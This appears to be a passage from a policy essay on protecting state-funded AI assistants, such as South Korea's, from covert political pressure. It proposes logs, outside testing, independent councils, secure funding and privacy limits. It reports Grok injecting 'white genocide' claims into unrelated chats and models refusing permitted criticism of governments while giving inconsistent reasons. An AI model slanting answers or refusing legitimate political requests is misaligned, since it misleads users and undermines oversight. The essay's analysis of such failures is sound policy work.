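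A blatant distortion could do more damage, but it is easier to notice. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatment, which anyone could recognise as a fault. Users would find it much harder to detect an assistant that consistently left out one side of a dispute over pensions.

Blame can also spread from one organisation to another. In BBC research cited by the EBU report, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. They held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. Their actual reactions may be milder than they predicted. Still, the three Korean services share the AI for All brand, so a scandal at one company could hurt the other two and the ministry.

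The most serious harm might be that people stop trusting the assistant's advice on matters unrelated to politics. Someone who catches it defending a minister may also stop believing what it says about the deadline for a housing benefit, and miss the payment. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that suspicion lowered trust in chatbots in general, which makes this plausible, but the decline was small and they did not ask about public services.

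## Which safeguards worked and how they would apply to an assistant

Six kinds of safeguard could reduce these risks, and governments have tried all of them on older media. Several worked for years under governments that accepted them, but failed quickly in Hungary and Poland when a new government did not. A rule for an assistant should therefore be hard to break without the public noticing, and should leave users another source of information if a government breaks it anyway.

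### Legal and usable alternatives

Alternatives protected people best when they were legal, cheap and under separate control. For example, Channel 4 could show a documentary that the BBC had refused to broadcast. Alternatives offered less protection when most newspapers barely appeared during Britain's 1926 General Strike, when Russia blocked rival messaging apps, and when many of Hungary's private outlets repeated the government's message.

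A country with a government assistant could start by offering a choice of providers at setup. The phone or app would list state-funded assistants beside private and foreign ones, in random order and with none preselected. The search engine experiment suggests this would mostly help people without a favourite. People can also stay with a default because they forget to change it, so the phone should show the choice again after a month or two, when they know how well their assistant works. Any coupon or refund should be valid for every lawful assistant.

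Public services need a similar rule. If only the three Korean consortia could connect their assistants to government systems, people who preferred another assistant would have to do without those functions. The state could instead open the connections to any assistant that passes the same security checks.

People should also be able to reach every service without an assistant, through a website, a telephone line or an office. To keep these routes from getting worse, the law could require agencies to process a paper claim as quickly as one submitted through an assistant. That would be expensive, and a ministry may be counting on closing offices to pay for its AI, so a promise to keep the offices open is not enough.

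### Separating the device from the content

On Minitel, separation worked because newspapers and other organisations owned the computers that held their pages. Separating the device from the state is of little use if the state still supplies the content. German households owned tunable radios after 1933, but this gave them little protection because the government controlled every domestic station.

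The ministry that pays for an assistant should therefore not write its instructions, choose its documents or run its servers. Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot, shows that organisations can divide such work. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains that Current AI, an international partnership, built Alpha Chat on Apertus, a public Swiss model. EPFL, one of the two universities that developed Apertus, does not run the chatbot or manage its users' data.

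A ministry could still pressure its partners, so the operator should publish the assistant's instructions, its sources and its rules for political questions. A public log should record every change and who asked for it. xAI changed Grok's instructions three times within a week in July 2025, so an annual report would be too slow. Each answer could carry a version number that lets users look up the instructions used to produce it. Inspectors would also need access to the live system, because an operator could give one account different settings, as VK can with Max.

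Outsiders also have to test the assistant's answers. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, asked 10 commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Some refusals cited a policy against criticising named leaders, but those models then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. Testers should therefore compare matched requests and ignore the assistant's explanation of its refusals.

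For a national assistant, the matched requests could differ only in the party or politician they name. Scoring the answers is harder. 서울신문's *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’* (2026) describes a Washington Post test of five chatbots on 20 sensitive questions. The test rated Gemini the most neutral because it reflected both sides. But giving both sides equal space can mislead people when one side has its facts wrong, and an assistant that refused every question would also look neutral. Testers should score accuracy, balance and refusals separately. The toolkit that accompanies the BBC/EBU study of news answers already counts refusing a legitimate news question as a fault.

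### Appointments that no single party controls

Media councils limited party control when no party could win a vote alone. Germany's cap on state-linked members has limited party control of ZDF since 2016. Poland's National Media Council included opposition members, but the ruling party had a permanent majority of one and could ignore them. In Hungary, Fidesz filled every seat on the Media Council.

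An assistant could have a supervisory council with 15 members, of whom no more than five have links to the state. If electing a director took three-fifths of the votes, a candidate would need nine votes and seven members could block the election, so the five state-linked members could neither elect nor block a director on their own. Staggered terms would stop a new government from replacing most of the council at once.

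The council would appoint the director and the outside testers, and approve general rules for political answers. It would have no say over individual answers. It could dismiss a director only for reasons already set out in law, and the director could appeal to a court.

This model does not fit South Korea perfectly, because private companies run the assistants and the state should not choose their managers. The science ministry chose the three consortia from six applicants (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). An independent panel could make that choice next time. The contracts could also forbid officials from cutting a company's funding or computing power because they disliked an answer its assistant gave.

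Germany relies largely on churches, trade unions and other social groups to nominate the independent council members. In a country where those groups are close to political parties, the same method could produce a partisan council even if no politicians sat on it.

### Funding that ministers cannot cut at will

Germany's fee commission has made political pressure on broadcasters' income slower and more visible, but a single state can still block an increase. A commission's advice therefore protects a broadcaster only to the extent that politicians have to follow it. In Hungary and Poland, public broadcasters came to depend on budgets that the ruling majority approved.

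Parliament could fix an assistant's funding for four years at a time, on the advice of an independent commission. When German states cannot agree on a new broadcasting fee, the old one stays in force, which rewards the states that blocked the change. Under a better law, the recommended amount would take effect automatically unless parliament voted for a different amount and published its reasons. The settlement should cover computing power as well as money, because a ministry could otherwise make the assistant slow and unreliable without cutting its budget.

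Minitel's charges rewarded companies for prolonging conversations, and South Korea's plan might do the same. The state should avoid this incentive, and could do so by paying companies a fixed grant plus an equal amount for each person who uses the assistant in a given month. A company would then receive the same amount for someone who asked one question as for someone who chatted for hours.

Secure funding also protects an assistant that works badly. Parliament should be able to close it at the end of a funding period, after a public evaluation, but not mid-period because of a dispute over its answers.

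### Courts that enforce the rules

Germany's Constitutional Court stopped Adenauer's television company and, in 2021, restored a fee increase. Poland's government ignored a similar court and then gained control of it through appointments. Courts can also be too slow, as in Nikolaus Brender's case at ZDF.

Software makes a faster remedy possible, because an operator can restore the assistant's earlier instructions in minutes. The law could let a court order that restoration within days, while it considers the full case. Users, opposition parties and the supervisory council should be able to bring such a case. The law should also guarantee the assistant's independence, because an owner can rewrite a company's charter at any time, as the German judges pointed out in 1961.

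Someone who has lost a benefit needs a simpler remedy than a constitutional case. In South Korea, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom asked the science ministry who would be responsible if an assistant gave a user wrong information about the basic pension. The ministry answered in writing that it plans to discuss terms of service under which the companies would receive complaints, investigate them and deal with compensation. It is also considering giving users access to the records they need to prove harm (서, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진⋯이용내역 공개하는 쪽으로*).

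Kim wants the law to guarantee that access. This would be safer than relying on terms of service, which companies can usually change. A claimant also should not have to work out which of several companies' models made the mistake. The public agency could accept the late claim and then recover the cost from the consortium.

### Limits on what the provider learns

Minitel's Kiosk billing hid callers' names from the services but not from the telephone company. VK can read messages on its Max messenger. Technical limits are more reliable than promises, but an assistant has to read a question to answer it, so most of the limits must apply to what happens afterwards.

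Ministries should receive only totals, and only for subjects that many people, perhaps 100, have asked about. Police should need a judge's order that names a person. The operator should delete conversations after a short period, such as 30 days, unless the user saves them. If someone needs a certificate, a separate service could check their identity without passing their name to the part of the system that stores their other questions.

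Location data needs similar care. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that the Korean service will detect users' locations and offer relevant services. That would help someone find a clinic, but a location stored beside a question about a protest could identify a likely participant. The assistant should ask for a location only when a task requires it, and delete it afterwards. President Lee has argued that "our data should be managed by us, utilised by us". Keeping data in the country may protect it from foreign companies and governments, but not from the Korean state.

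Deletion can hurt a user who later needs to prove that the assistant gave the wrong deadline. The operator could solve this by giving each answer a digital signature, a code that shows who produced a text and whether anyone has altered it. A user who saved the signed answer would have proof even after the operator deleted its copy.

Users should also be able to see who has opened their records. 이 reads the Korean privacy commissioner's September speech as a call for something similar, in which people could check what they had authorised an assistant to do and which official data it had used.

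### A minister asks for a different answer

Suppose a government proposes raising the pension age from 65 to 67. When people ask who would lose, the government's assistant explains that manual workers would lose most because they tend to die younger. The pensions minister wants the assistant to say that the reform will make pensions secure for everyone.

Without safeguards, the minister can change the assistant's answers by telephoning the head of the agency that runs it. The agency head or the company that supplies the software could refuse, but the minister can dismiss the agency head, and the company's contract is due for renewal. An engineer then adds a sentence to the assistant's secret instructions or removes a critical study from the documents it searches.

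A regular user might notice the new answer, but would not know whether someone had ordered it, because an assistant's answers vary anyway. A freedom of information request would probably not help. In 2026 the Oversight Board asked 16 government agencies in five countries whether they had sought users' prompts from AI companies or changes to chatbots' answers. None provided the information (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). Many said they had no such information or no relevant policy. That may well be true, but an official could ask for a change by telephone without leaving a document to find.

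The user could complain, but only to the agency that had made the change. In court, the user would need evidence they did not have. Their best remedy would be to open another assistant, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong with the original one.

Officials also apply pressure openly. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, describes a letter in which Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, called a chatbot's ranking involving Donald Trump "objectively" wrong. Nobody sued, but FIRE argues that the threat put considerable pressure on the company to change its answers. Because the letter was public, outsiders could at least read and dispute it.

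With all the safeguards in place, the minister has to use the same public correction form as everyone else. If the answer leaves out that the pension fund is running short of money, the minister is right to ask for that to be added. The director, whom the minister cannot dismiss, adds it but keeps the fact about manual workers, and publishes the request with the reasons for the decision. If the minister phones instead, the director must by law record the call. The company can also refuse the minister without risking its contract or its chips.

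Somebody might still give in and change the answer secretly. Suppose that outside testers put the question to the assistant 200 times a week, from accounts that look like anyone else's. Before the call, 160 of the answers (80%) mention manual workers. Afterwards, only 120 (60%) do. If nothing had really changed, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be:

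√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.046

The share fell by 0.20, more than four times the standard error, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could still be innocent, such as a new version of the model, so the testers check the public log. If the log contains no explanation, the council inspects the live system.

A citizen can now complain to the council, which must reply within a fixed time, and then go to a court, which can order the operator to restore the old answer. The assistant shows a correction to people who ask about the reform. Anyone who lost money because of the altered answer can claim compensation. The other assistants on the setup screen are still available.

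These rules are better at stopping private pressure by telephone than at stopping a government with the votes to repeal them. They could also miss self-censorship, like that of the *Panorama* producers who held back without being ordered to. Weekly tests detect changes in the assistant's answer on pensions, but timid staff could have softened that answer before the assistant launched. To catch that, testers would have to compare the answer with those of other assistants and with the evidence on pensions.

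### A "BBC for AI"

Supporters of public AI disagree about which parts of this system the state should own. Chatham House, a London policy institute, has published a proposal for a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC. It would have a charter, about £250 million in initial funding and preferential access to public computers. Most of its later income would come from the people and organisations that use its products.

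The proposal uses the early BBC as a financial model because the BBC's share of radio sales gave it a reason to make programmes that people wanted. Income from users would also leave ministers with less power over the corporation's budget, but it would give the corporation the same incentive as a private company to increase use. The corporation would have access to public computers only if it complied with its mission, so whoever judged its compliance would have power over it.

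A copy of the BBC would also inherit its weaknesses. British Broadcasting Challenge's *Rebuilding the BBC* (2023), from a group that supports public service broadcasting, called for protecting charter renewal and the choice of chair from government influence. An AI corporation would need those protections from the start. It would also need a lot of money. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists financial viability among the arguments against a related proposal for public service online media.

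Another version gives the job to the BBC itself. Liverpool Hope University's *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General* describes Professor David Reid's plan for a trusted national AI platform, modelled on the BBC's computer literacy project of the 1980s. The plan would draw on the BBC's established name and its experience of teaching the public. But the BBC's income has fallen sharply, and an assistant that made mistakes about politics could weaken the trust that makes the plan attractive.

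### A public option and open national models

Schneier's public option would keep commercial models available, so people could compare answers and switch if the government's model became slanted. But the government would decide how to train and deploy its own models. Schneier regards these decisions as an opportunity for political oversight and public participation, but they are also where a ministry could do the most lasting damage. His proposal relies on a transparent and accountable agency to run the programme, and the history of broadcasting suggests that setting up such an agency is the hard part.

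Switzerland has reduced this problem by publishing nearly everything about its national model, Apertus. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that they released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also publish the training data, the source code, a charter of the model's values and intermediate versions from training. CSCS (2026) says institutions can adapt the model to their own needs.

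This openness protects people in a way that no broadcaster could. If a future Swiss government demanded a more obedient model, anyone with enough computing power could keep running the old one. Researchers could also compare the two models and search the new training data for added propaganda. They would need software for the search, because the first version alone was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

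A ministry could build a closed assistant on an open model such as Apertus by adding secret instructions and storing every conversation, so the operator would still need to follow the rules on logs, tests and privacy. Alpha Chat has some relevant features, including showing the tools it uses during a conversation and one-click deletion of all data. People may also prefer a stronger commercial assistant. Apertus's larger version has about a seventh as many weights as SK Telecom's biggest model, although size is only a rough guide to quality.

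### Funding access without running an assistant

A government could instead pay for people to use AI and let others provide the assistants. Malta's free subscriptions and President Lee's suggestion of AI coupons come close to this. South Korea's government also plans to withdraw eventually, and 최 describes its role as "market organiser".

Under a coupon scheme, there would be no government assistant for a minister to change if they disliked an answer. People could switch providers if theirs began to favour the government. But the state would have to decide which assistants qualified, and it could use that power to reward obedient companies. The criteria should therefore cover only matters such as security, privacy and accessibility, and a rejected company should be able to appeal to a court.

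Critics of dependence on foreign technology would object that most of the coupons might go to American companies. South Korea's requirement for domestic models addresses this but gives the ministry more influence over the industry. Coupons also would not help someone who cannot use a smartphone, but SK Telecom's telephone service might.

### Risks of commercial defaults

A commercial assistant can also be a default, and its owner may have political views, advertisers to please or debts to pay. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, went bankrupt in 2026. *챗봇에 털어놓은 속마음이 경매판에?* (유, 2026) reports that data from 21 million accounts, including records of emotional crises, were up for sale, and that more than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to teenagers. The attorneys general of 42 American states moved to block the sale. Limits that apply only to ministries would not protect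 these users, so the law should also stop a failed company from selling conversations to pay its creditors.

Private ownership does not prevent government influence either. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers it speculative that companies do this. Even if they do, a government that decides which answers are distortions gains influence over assistants it does not own. The Oversight Board found that the models it tested, which were accessible from a country with strong protection for free speech, were still more reluctant to criticise repressive governments. It could not determine whether government pressure, training data or company policy was responsible.

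These risks are a good argument for a public alternative, but a weaker one for exempting it from safeguards. Like a company, a government can mislead users or sell their secrets, but it can also prosecute users, stop their benefits or ban competing assistants. The rules on logs, outside tests and conversation records should therefore apply to any assistant that becomes a national default, while the rules on appointments and public money are needed mainly where the state is involved.
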